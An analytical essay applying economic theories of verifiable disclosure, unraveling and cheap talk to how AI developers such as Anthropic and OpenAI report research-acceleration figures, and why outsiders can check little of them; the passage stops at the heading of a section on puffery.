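# Verifiability, cheap talk and puffery in AI developers' claims of research acceleration

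## What developers claim, and what it would take to check it

Research acceleration is how much faster AI research goes with the help of AI systems than it would without them. The companies that build the most capable systems use them every day to write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs. In 2026 two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published a good deal about how much this helps, but outsiders can check little of it.

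Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic wrote in early November in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

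A speedup figure is any number that someone offers as a measure of research acceleration, whatever it actually measures. The definition is this broad because the eight, the four and the doubling that defines Anthropic's threshold measure different things, and the research intern is not a measure of speed.

### One researcher, four quantities

Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week. She spends twenty hours writing code and twenty on everything else, such as reading, choosing experiments, talking to colleagues and interpreting results. An AI system now lets her write code ten times faster, and the rest of her job does not change.

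If a researcher spends twenty hours of a forty-hour week coding, and AI makes her ten times faster at it, her *speed on one task* has risen tenfold. Her coding now takes two hours, so she finishes a week's work in 22 hours. Her *researcher uplift* is 40 divided by 22, or about 1.8, which means that the AI helps her as much as working 1.8 times faster at everything would. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a tenfold uplift as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. In general, if a task takes up a share *p* of someone's time and becomes *s* times faster, the uplift is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast coding would give this researcher an uplift of only 2, because the other twenty hours of work remain. She might do somewhat better by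 using the time she saves to write more code. If she keeps coding for twenty hours a week, she will produce ten times as much code, but how much more research results depends on how useful the extra code is.

If everyone in her lab gets the same 1.8x uplift, the lab's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase when people work faster. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experimental computing matter equally, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labor. The square root of 1.8 gives the lab an *overall research speedup* of about 1.35, which is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, not counting growth in computing power.

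Models also improve because developers train them on more chips. The *rate of capability progress* is how fast the models' abilities rise from all causes. If half of the lab's past progress came from more computing power, and that half continues at its old pace, capabilities now rise about 1.17 times as fast as before. If the lab instead doubled the pace at which it adds computing power in the same year, capabilities would rise about 1.7 times as fast, and AI would account for little of the speedup.

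A developer could therefore honestly report the same change in how people work as 10, 1.8, 1.35 or 1.17. The exact values depend on invented shares and a crude model, but the figures would shrink under other assumptions too, as long as something other than coding limits the work.

Cotra works backward from a doubling in the rate of capability progress to the researcher uplift it would require. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, which would take a roughly four- to ninefold uplift. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, she thinks sustaining the doubled pace today would take perhaps a tenfold uplift, though she calls that number very uncertain. If she is even roughly right, a doubling of capability progress is a much bigger claim than an eightfold rise in code.

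Anthropic's figure of eight measures the output of one activity, so it is closest to speed on one task, and the company calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The fourfold figure from its staff is an attempt to estimate researcher uplift. The threshold in the S-1 combines two quantities. Anthropic meets it when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. OpenAI defines its research intern by ability, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A lab could have such a system and go no faster if checking the system's work took researchers as long as doing the work themselves.

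Even a figure that seems to show how much faster one task gets done may measure something else. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model rewrite a small training program to run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The 52 measures how much faster the program runs, and it depends heavily on how slow the original program was. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, but the result doesn't show how much faster a person with Mythos Preview would get through a week's work. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup.

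### Hard and soft information

A lender can show a stranger the record of a borrower's payments. The lender may also know from years of dealing with the borrower that he is honest, but can't pass that knowledge on. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, survey the research that grew out of this difference. People can record, pass on and check *hard information* without having been there. *Soft information* depends on judgment or context, and no third party can check it. The two are ends of a continuum.

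A number is hard information only if everyone means the same thing by it. If a bank scored its borrowers' honesty from one to five, everyone using the score would have to agree on what a three meant. Nineteenth-century credit agencies worked on this problem by collecting the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers and turning them into standard ratings, which a distant merchant could use without knowing anyone in the town. Liberti and Petersen call this process hardening. It makes information easier to pass on but loses some of its content.

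Anthropic's code figure is close to hard information, because software teams log every change and two people who counted the lines by the same rules would get the same total. The fourfold estimate is soft information, even though it is a number, because two employees who both answer "four" may mean different things. Like the old credit ratings, it condenses many private impressions into one figure that is easy to repeat.

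OpenAI's research intern is harder to classify. The company counts how often its agents succeed, and in November it reported that they finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But whether a system with that record should be called an intern is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling, which looks measurable, but also the word "plausibly", which is open to interpretation. The S-1 adds a forecast.

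Bertomeu and Marinovic (2016) draw the line more strictly in *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*. They reserve "hard" for information whose value someone has verified, and count forecasts, unaudited statements and press releases as soft. By that standard the code figure is soft too. Anthropic's engineers can query the log, but readers of the essay have only the company's word for what it contains. The figure would become hard for outsiders if Anthropic showed them the log, or if someone they trusted checked the figure against it.

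### Why a claim goes unchecked

Sometimes a claim cannot be checked because the evidence does not exist. Research acceleration is a comparison between what a lab did and what it would have done without AI, and nobody has observed what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done in 2026 without AI. A company could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning tasks to people with and without AI and timing both groups. This experiment would cost money and take the best tools away from highly paid staff, and neither Anthropic's essay nor OpenAI's September report contains one. OpenAI writes that measures closer to research progress itself are complex to develop and validate.

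Tests of the models are also becoming less informative. Mythos Preview was already near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

In other cases the evidence exists but the developer keeps it secret. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw internal performance data, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed.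 It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The missing material includes the grounds for the 80% estimate, so readers have to take METR's reasoning on trust.

Developers can address secrecy by letting a trusted outsider look at the evidence, but this has limits. METR looked, and reports that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

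The most common problem with the published figures is that the evidence behind them, which is sometimes public, does not measure what developers claim. OpenAI reports that its research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent. An agent that makes no progress in those hours adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. OpenAI says that such data is "relatively easy to measure, but can be hard to interpret".

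In November the company published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Even the outputs do not move together. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that code per contributor in OpenAI's charts rises about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levels off. If code were a good guide to research, one would expect experiments to increase too. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of computing power or larger experiments. Still, an auditor with access to every log could confirm both curves and be no closer to knowing how much faster the research goes. That would take an argument, missing here, that connects what the logs measure to the speed of research.

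### Who is listening

Several audiences see a developer's speedup figure, and they do not all favor the same one. Investors and customers have reason to like a large speedup. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for businesses, shortly after a passage on how its subscriptions and usage-based prices let customers spend more. Recruits probably like a large speedup too. A researcher choosing between employers can learn from OpenAI's September report that a tenth of its research staff each use more than $7,000 a day in tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

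A developer may want its rivals to believe it is ahead, but it does not want to show them how it got there. The details that would persuade a sceptic are often the ones a competitor could use. Anthropic, for example, described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A company has a reason to play down acceleration to regulators and to outside reviewers of its safety rules. Developers have written acceleration thresholds into these rules so that crossing one will prompt more caution, and a company close to a threshold may prefer the milder reading of ambiguous data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning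 threshold. This shows that Anthropic had room to understate acceleration, but not that it did so.

Developers present their figures to the public and to lawmakers as a warning. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that the company wants to "give people a sense of what's coming". OpenAI says it publishes to inform public debate, and argues that the law should require companies to track how close they are to AI that improves itself. A company's warning about how fast its product is improving also advertises that product. This does little to show whether the figures are inflated, because accurate figures would be equally open to the same suspicion.

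These motives can lead to overstatement or understatement, even within one company in the same year, so a reader cannot correct for them by reducing every figure by a fixed amount. Anthropic put the eightfold rise in code near the top of its June essay. In its November S-1, it went only as far as "may imminently meet" in describing the threshold, while Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

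## Unraveling: why silence is revealing when claims can be proved

A developer's motive to exaggerate does less harm if the developer can prove its claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions a seller with provable information will reveal all of it, including the parts that hurt sales, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this process *unraveling*. It depends on *verifiable disclosure*, in which the seller backs its statements with evidence and so can be silent or vague but cannot lie.

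### Four developers

Suppose four developers have overall research speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 1 means that AI makes no difference. An investor knows the four values but not which developer has which, so it considers each value equally likely for any given developer. Each developer can either prove its figure at no cost or say nothing, and each wants the investor to think its speedup is as high as possible.

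If all four keep quiet, the investor assigns each of them the average, 2.5. That suits the developers at 1 and 2, but the developers at 3 and 4 would do better to prove their figures. The investor can work this out, so she concludes that a silent developer must be at 1 or 2 and lowers her estimate for silence to 1.5. Now the developer at 2 is better off proving its figure too. That leaves only the developer at 1, and the investor's estimate for silence falls to 1. This last developer gains nothing by speaking or by keeping quiet, since the investor infers its figure either way.

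These are steps in reasoning and take no time. If the developers expect the investor to think this way, three of them will publish proofs at once, and she will correctly assign a 1 to the fourth.

Grossman's example was a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may write the exact number on the box, write something vaguer or leave it blank, but may not write anything false. If the box is blank, buyers will assume it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three".

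Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers would set themselves apart in a competitive market. He was more interested in a monopolist selling to new, one-time customers, and he showed that it could not hide its quality either. Suppose the monopolist would make the same statement whether its product was good or bad. Buyers would then pay a price between the values of the good product and the bad one. A seller with a good product could get more by proving its quality, so it would not make that statement. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, which makes the argument relevant to AI, where there are few leading developers and their speedup figures have almost no track record.

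Milgrom reached the same result by thinking about averages. In the example above, any developer can guarantee itself an estimate at least as high as its true figure by proving that figure. The true figures average 2.5, and a rational investor's estimates are right on average, so they must also average 2.5. No developer can therefore get more than its true figure, because another would have to get less, and that developer could avoid this by proving its own figure.

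Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Similarly, if a developer tracks twenty measures of productivity and publishes three, a sceptical reader will suspect that the other seventeen look no better than the weakest of the three. Milgrom's rule assumes that the items are independent and comparable, so it applies only roughly to measures such as lines of code and experiments per researcher, which are neither.

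### What the argument needs

Unraveling goes all the way only if several things are true at once:

- Evidence exists that would prove the figure.
- The speaker cannot lie, though it may keep quiet or be vague.
- Showing the evidence costs nothing.
- Listeners know that the speaker has the evidence.
- Listeners know which way the speaker wants to push them.
- Listeners are sceptical enough to ask who would gain by staying silent.

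Two common innocent reasons for silence are that proof would have downsides for the developer, such as helping its rivals, and that the developer may never have measured its speedup. Other conditions must also hold for silence to be revealing, including that evidence exists.

Suppose the four developers can claim anything but prove nothing. The developer at 4 wants to distinguish itself from the others, but it can only say "4", and the developer at 1 can say "4" just as easily. Unless the investor has some other reason to believe one of them, she learns nothing from the claim and keeps her estimate at 2.5 for everyone. Unraveling never starts, because it requires the fastest developers to leave the silent group in a way that the slower ones cannot copy.

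Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check this, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means. Grossman notes that when buyers cannot tell sellers apart, good and bad sellers get the same price.

Most claims about research acceleration cannot be proved. A developer whose research really runs four times as fast with AI could not prove it today, because there is no record of the same lab working without AI. A developer's failure to publish a speedup figure is therefore only weak evidence that AI has not sped up its research much. It may have a large speedup and see no point in publishing another number it cannot prove. Silence about code volume or agents' success rates is more suspicious, because companies keep those records and could show them to an outsider. But that silence is evidence about code or agents, and only indirectly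 about the speed of research.

Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove their quality can offer a warranty instead. A lawyer who cannot prove her skill can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses, terms under which a bad lawyer would earn less. This works if buyers can observe some later event whose probability depends only on the seller's quality. An AI developer could promise its customers a refund if its next model fell short of a given benchmark score. But the score would also depend on how much computing power the company bought in the meantime, so a developer with slow research and plenty of chips could safely make the same promise.

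The condition about motives matters even when the evidence is perfect. If the four developers are talking to a regulator and want to look slow, the argument runs in reverse. The developers at 1 and 2 prove their figures first, the developer at 3 follows, and the regulator reads silence as a 4. So the same silence can imply the lowest figure to an investor and the highest to a regulator, depending on what each thinks the developer wants.

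Now suppose that a listener cannot tell whether a developer wants to look fast or slow, and thinks the two are equally likely. She starts by estimating a silent developer's figure at 2.5. Developers who want to look fast prove their figures if they are at 3 or 4, and those who want to look slow do so if they are at 1 or 2. The silent ones are the slow developers who want to look fast and the fast developers who want to look slow. Their figures still average 2.5, so the listener has no reason to change her estimate. On average, half of the developers can stay silent without revealing anything about their figures, even though nobody lies and every developer could prove its figure for free.

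AI developers are close to this situation, because they speak to investors and regulators at the same time. Even if research acceleration could be proved, a reader who didn't know which audience mattered most to a company would not know how to interpret its silence.

### Proof that is true but vague

A developer may be able to prove something about its speedup without giving the exact figure, for example by showing an auditor enough evidence to establish that it is "at least 1.5". In the four-developer example, this is true of the developers at 2, 3 and 4, whose average is 3. But a sceptical investor will read it as 2, because the developer at 3 could have proved "at least 3" and the developer at 4 could have proved "4". If speedups could take any value, the investor would read "at least 1.5" as exactly 1.5, just as Grossman's buyers conclude that a box labeled "at least six" holds six apples.

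The investor assumes the least favorable value that a vague statement allows. Developers who expect this gain by raising the lower limit of their claims as far as they truthfully can, which is up to the true value.

Reading silence this way demands a lot of the listener. According to Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a single interested speaker can be enough to bring out all the relevant information, but only if the listener thinks strategically and knows which variables matter and what the speaker wants. If she doesn't meet these conditions, competition among speakers does not solve the problem in general, though it can help a great deal when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Rival AI developers are opposed in one sense, since each would be glad to show that a competitor's speedup is lower than advertised. But they don't have the competitor's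 logs, so they can do little more than raise doubts.

The least favorable reading is also right only when the speaker knows more than it says. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic does not imply that the true figure is 1.1, because the range reflects METR's own uncertainty and METR was not trying to promote a high number. If Anthropic knew the figure precisely, wanted to look fast and published the same range, then 1.1 would be the sensible reading. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer that gives a wide range is hiding a low figure or is the only one being honest about how little anyone knows.

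### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Economists have tested this in the laboratory, where they can make sure that the evidence exists and nobody lies, leaving the question of whether people are sceptical enough of silence.

In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, Li and Schipper (2020) paired 372 participants at the University of California, Davis, as sellers and buyers. In the main version of the game, the seller saw a quality from 1 to 4 and sent the buyer a list of possible qualities, which had to include the true one. A seller with quality 2 could send "2", "2 or 3", or all four numbers, which gave the buyer no information. The buyer then chose to buy one to four units. Sellers earned $4 per unit, so they always wanted to sell more. Buyers earned most when the number of units matched the quality.

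Half of the participants played this version for thirty rounds. In 75.7% of cases, the lowest number on the seller's list was the true quality and the buyer bought exactly that many units, which is the outcome theory predicts. Random choices would have produced this outcome 11.7% of the time. Li and Schipper had expected the prediction to hold less often, partly because regulators require disclosure in financial and real estate markets. They took this as a sign that unraveling fails there, since a law against lying would be enough if it worked. These requirements are only indirect evidence about real markets, because governments may have other reasons for them.

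Buyers did less well when messages were vague. Between 59% and 99% of their purchases matched the theory, and the share fell as the seller's list grew longer. Li and Schipper count one step of reasoning for a buyer to respond correctly to a single number and seven for a list of all four, which is equivalent to silence. Silence is therefore the hardest message to interpret, and it is also the message a seller with something to hide would prefer to send.

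*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

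Silence can benefit a developer even when only some of its audience is naive. In the example of the four developers, who again want to look fast, naive investors might take silence to mean the average, 2.5, while the rest read it as a 1. If each developer cares about the average impression it makes, the developer at 1 gains from silence if even one investor is naive, and the developer at 2 gains if more than two thirds are. The developers at 3 and 4 will always prove their figures, since silence can never make them look better than 2.5. Developers therefore disclose good news and withhold bad news, which is the pattern that Jin and colleagues found.

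Feedback may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The receivers whom Jin and colleagues found too trusting played without repeated feedback. Li and Schipper's buyers saw their earnings after every round, which was enough to work out the true quality, and they also took turns as sellers. But Li and Schipper found only weak evidence that people learned over the thirty rounds, so practice cannot explain the whole difference.

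People who follow AI developers' claims get hardly any feedback of this kind. An investor who gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt will probably never find out what its speedup was, because nobody will have measured it. A VoxEU column about the experiment by Jin and colleagues concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". That is good advice when a company could show its records but chooses not to. For research acceleration itself, more suspicion of silence would mainly pressure developers to publish a number, whether or not they had evidence for it.

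## Cheap talk: what a claim without proof can still convey

Without proof, the four developers in the earlier example could tell the investor nothing, because each would claim a speedup of 4. This is an extreme case of what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Some cheap talk is informative. For example, a driver's left-turn signal is informative because the driver gains nothing by lying. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk has different effects when speaker and listener want the same thing than when they want opposite things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when their interests only partly agree.

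### A developer that wants to look slightly faster

In their model, a sender knows the truth, and a receiver who doesn't acts on what the sender tells her. Suppose the sender is a developer that knows its overall research speedup, and the receiver is an investor who has to estimate it. The investor wants her estimate to be right, but the developer wants it to be too high by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias, and no higher. The developer might fear, for example, that an investor who expected far too much would sell her shares when the results came in. Both sides know *b*.

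In the standard version, the truth *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the investor's estimate is *a*, she loses (*a* − *t*)² and the developer loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². With squared losses, her best estimate is the average of the values the developer's message leaves possible.

If the investor believed exact figures, the developer would add *b* to the true one. She would expect this and subtract *b*, so the developer would add 2*b*, and so on. Exact claims therefore can't be credible, however small the bias is. Rough claims can be, because they prevent small exaggerations. If the only words available are "low" and "high", the developer can exaggerate only by calling a low figure "high", which may push the investor's estimate further above the truth than the developer wants.

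Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the speaker, here the developer, in effect reports only which of several ranges contains its figure. An equilibrium is a pattern of talking and listening that neither side wants to change, given what the other does.

The cuts between the ranges must be placed so that a developer exactly at a cut is indifferent between the two messages, or others close to the cut would switch. Let the range below the cut have width *w* and the range above it width *v*. The investor's estimates are the midpoints of the ranges, so one is *w*/2 below the cut and the other is *v*/2 above it. The developer at the cut wants an estimate *b* above the cut, and it is indifferent only if that point is halfway between the two midpoints. So *w*/2 + *b* = *v*/2 − *b*, or *v* = *w* + 4*b*.

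Each range is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be greater than zero,

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

This limits the number of distinct messages. The smaller the bias, the more messages fit.

With a bias of 1/20, three messages fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 / 20 is 0.6, which is less than 1, but four do not, because 2 × 4 × 3 / 20 is 1.2, which is more than 1. The lowest range has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or 2/15, which puts the cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. Doubling each position and adding 1 converts these results to true speedups spread evenly from 1 to 3, where a bias of 1/20 means that the developer wants its speedup to look 0.1 higher than it is.

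| Message | True speedup | Width of range | Investor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 1 to 1.27 | 0.27 | 1.13 |
| "Noticeably" | 1.27 to 1.93 | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| "A lot" | 1.93 to 3 | 1.07 | 2.47 |

A developer at 1.27 wants the investor to think it is at 1.37, which is equally far from 1.13 and 1.60. The words can be anything, as long as both sides know which range each one stands for.

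The top message is the vaguest and covers more than half of the possible speedups. When AI has helped a developer only a little, an investor can learn the speedup quite precisely, but "a lot" could mean almost anything from 2 to 3. Even so, the three messages convey a good deal of information, reducing the standard deviation of the investor's error from 0.58 with no message to 0.25.

The formula gives the most that talk can convey. The same bias also allows an equilibrium with only two messages, and a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the investor ignores every message and the developer, knowing this, says whatever it likes. A babbling equilibrium always exists. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky notes that both sides prefer it in this version of the model.

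When the bias *b* is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. An equilibrium with two messages requires 4*b* to be less than 1, and a single message that everyone sends conveys nothing. On the scale from 1 to 3, a developer with this bias wants to look at least 0.5 faster than it is. Suppose its true speedup is 1, the lowest possible. If it admitted this, the investor would think its speedup was 1, and if it sent the same message as everyone else, she would think 2. It wants her to think 1.5 or more, which is at least as close to 2 as to 1, so it gains nothing by admitting the truth. Faster developers have even less reason to send the low message.

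### A developer that always wants to look faster

A company that is raising money probably has no such modest target. It would rather have investors believe in a threefold speedup than a twofold one, whatever its true speedup is.

The four developers without proof were in this position, and different wording would not have helped them. If "dramatic" led an investor to a higher estimate than "modest", every developer would say "dramatic", and she would learn nothing from the word.

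Without proof, this kind of speaker tells the investor nothing, but when proof exists, the same motive leads to unraveling and the speaker tells her everything.

The argument assumes that the developer wants to push all its listeners in the same direction. Farrell and Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience with opposed interests can make talk more credible. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), from a lecture series on how managers talk to markets, cites a 1994 model in which a manager who wants to impress investors but not competitors gives believable ranges.

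### Comparisons can stay credible

A company that always wants to look faster can still make a believable claim about where AI helps it most. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) showed that comparisons can remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose an investor thinks that a developer's speedups in coding and in choosing experiments are independent, and that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. The developer wants the sum of her two estimates to be as high as possible. If the developer says that coding has gained more, she raises her estimate for coding from 2 to 2.33 and lowers her estimate for choosing experiments from 2 to 1.67. If it says the reverse, she swaps the two numbers. The sum is 4 either way, so the developer has no reason to lie about which has gained more.

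If the developer benefited more from a high estimate for coding than from one for experiments, it would be tempted to name coding every time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some comparison is credible even then, because the listener can allow for the temptation. The listener raises her estimate for coding only slightly when the developer names coding, but raises her estimate for experiments a lot when it names experiments.

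Comparisons can also help the speaker. In an example from Wolitzky, a buyer will take at most one of two products, and the seller cares only about making a sale. If the seller truthfully says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds.

But in the example of the two speedups, the investor's estimate of the total doesn't change. When the speaker's gain is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, the speaker can credibly reveal almost everything except the sum itself. A developer with ten research activities could credibly describe nearly all the differences between them and still tell the investor nothing about how much AI helps overall, which is what someone needs to know to judge how fast research is going.

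Wolitzky also questions how robust these results are. The developer tells the truth only because it is exactly indifferent between the two statements. Even a slight private preference for talking about coding could decide what it says. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply in part by showing that some information still gets through if the listener is nearly certain what the speaker wants.

### When exaggeration has a cost

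Lying usually has some cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models this cost as rising faster the further a claim is from the truth. It can represent the risk of a penalty after an audit, the effort of doctoring records or a dislike of lying.

In the earlier case where true speedups run from 1 to 3 and the developer wants to look 0.5 faster than it is, cheap talk conveys nothing. If overstating its speedup by some amount hurts the developer as much as the investor's estimate missing the developer's target by the same amount, then under Kartik's formulas a developer with a true speedup of 1 claims 1, a developer at 1.5 claims about 1.92, and a developer at 2 claims about 2.47. Every developer above about 2.32 claims 3.

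An investor who understands this reads a claim of 2.47 as 2, and a claim of 3 as something between 2.32 and 3. She isn't fooled on average, but the developer still has to exaggerate, because if a developer at 2 told the truth, she would take it for an exaggerating developer at about 1.57. The highest claims bunch together at 3 because each developer has to claim more than the slower ones do, and 3 is the top of the scale.

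In Kartik's model, as the penalty for lying rises, claims get closer to the truth and fewer developers make the highest claim, so the outcome approaches unraveling. If the penalty is close to zero and developers always want to look as fast as possible, they all claim the maximum and the investor learns nothing. Anywhere between these extremes, silence doesn't help a slow developer if the investor reads it as the lowest figure.

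Gullible listeners can also lead to inflated claims, even when lying carries no penalty. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a speaker who cares about the average impression it makes on an audience in which some listeners believe whatever they hear. If the true value has no upper limit, the speaker's claim exceeds it by *b* divided by the credulous share of the audience.

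Suppose a developer's true figure is 2, it wants investors' average estimate to be 2.1, and one investor in five is credulous. It claims 2.5. The credulous fifth believe it, the others subtract 0.5, and the average is 2.1. If only one investor in twenty is credulous, the developer has to claim 4 to get the same average. A more sceptical audience hears bigger exaggerations, and the few who still believe them are further from the truth. The sophisticated investors lose nothing, since they can work out the true figure exactly. Kartik and colleagues see this as a case for rules that protect naive investors, such as requiring banks to separate their analysts from their deal-makers.

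*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) likewise finds, in a related model, that naive listeners lead to inflated language but more precise information. Both can happen at once because sophisticated listeners know how to discount the inflation. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) points out that a lie need not deceive anyone and that people can deceive without lying.

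Credulous listeners restrain a developer only if it doesn't want to seem faster than some target. A company that always wants to look faster would gain from every exaggeration they believed, so it would have no reason to stop unless lying also harmed it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on paired participants. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the sender's number. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded that number by a set amount, which varied from 0.5 to 4. The theory allows complete honesty when this amount is 0.5, but predicts that when it is 4, messages will convey no information and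 the receiver will always choose 5.

As the theory predicts, less information got through when the two sides' interests were further apart. But messages were informative even when the gap was 4. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. The senders were exaggerating, as in the models with lying costs or credulous listeners, but a receiver who knew the pattern could learn from their messages. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that play moved toward the theory's predictions over 31 rounds.

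Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Among participants who reasoned a step further, senders claimed the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and receivers subtracted the difference in interests from the number they heard. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of the participants into types like these.

Later experiments have found extra honesty so regularly that Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, took it as given and looked for the cause. The cause might be a dislike of lying or mistaken beliefs about how the other side thinks. They paired participants and had teammates exchange advice on how to play, which revealed what each expected of the opponents. The same participants also reported private information in a task with no opponent.

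Most truthful messages about private information were the sender's best reply to what she expected the receiver to do. Senders' honesty in the task without an opponent did little to predict their honesty toward an opponent. Lafky and colleagues conclude that beliefs about opponents explain the extra honesty better than a preference for telling the truth does.

This is a reason not to count on similar honesty from companies. Employees who dislike lying might also dislike it at work. But if honesty depends on what speakers expect of their listeners, it may disappear in a communications department that has studied its audience. The experiments can't show whether it does, because nobody in them spoke for a company.

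### How well the models fit AI developers

Some of the assumptions fit AI developers well, because most of their claims are hard to check and they have reason to make investors think they are moving fast. If no other factors mattered, their general statements about speed would convey almost no information.

Some of their claims are riskier to make than others, though. If Anthropic had invented its eightfold rise in code per engineer, the figure would contradict logs that its own engineers can query. Saying what the rise means for research is much safer, because logs cannot disprove an interpretation. Kartik makes a similar point about ordinary firms, which can manipulate an earnings report only at a cost but can add explanations for free. We should therefore expect developers to exaggerate more when interpreting their numbers than when reporting them. Legal penalties and the embarrassment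 of a failed prediction can also make some statements risky.

The models usually assume that listeners know what the speaker wants, which is doubtful for AI developers. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts, in which investors can't tell whether an analyst shares their interests or wants to promote a stock. Bad news is then credible, because an analyst promoting a stock wouldn't invent it, but good news could come from either kind of analyst. By this reasoning, an investor can take Anthropic seriously when it warns that its eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. A regulator should be more careful with the same warning, since a developer close to a safety threshold may want its progress to look slow.

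The cheap-talk model assumes that the sender knows the truth, and this is the assumption that fits developers worst. Like their readers, developers have no record of the same work done without AI. The Anthropic staff who gave a median estimate of fourfold may have sincerely believed it and been wrong. If the true figure were 2 and the staff thought it was 4, raising the penalty for lying would change nothing, because they wouldn't be lying. A reader also couldn't correct the figure by working out what the company wanted her to think, because the error wouldn't come from the company's motives. She would need separate evidence on how well people judge their own speedup.

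*Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that a listener sometimes does better when she is unsure whether the speaker is informed. The result concerns strategic speakers, so it gives little reassurance about sincere speakers who overestimate.

Even if staff answer a poll sincerely, the company can use their answers strategically. Someone decides whether the poll goes into a public essay and how near the top. An executive who privately thought fourfold was too high could still truthfully report it as the staff's median answer.

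## Puffery: why public statements are enthusiastic and vague

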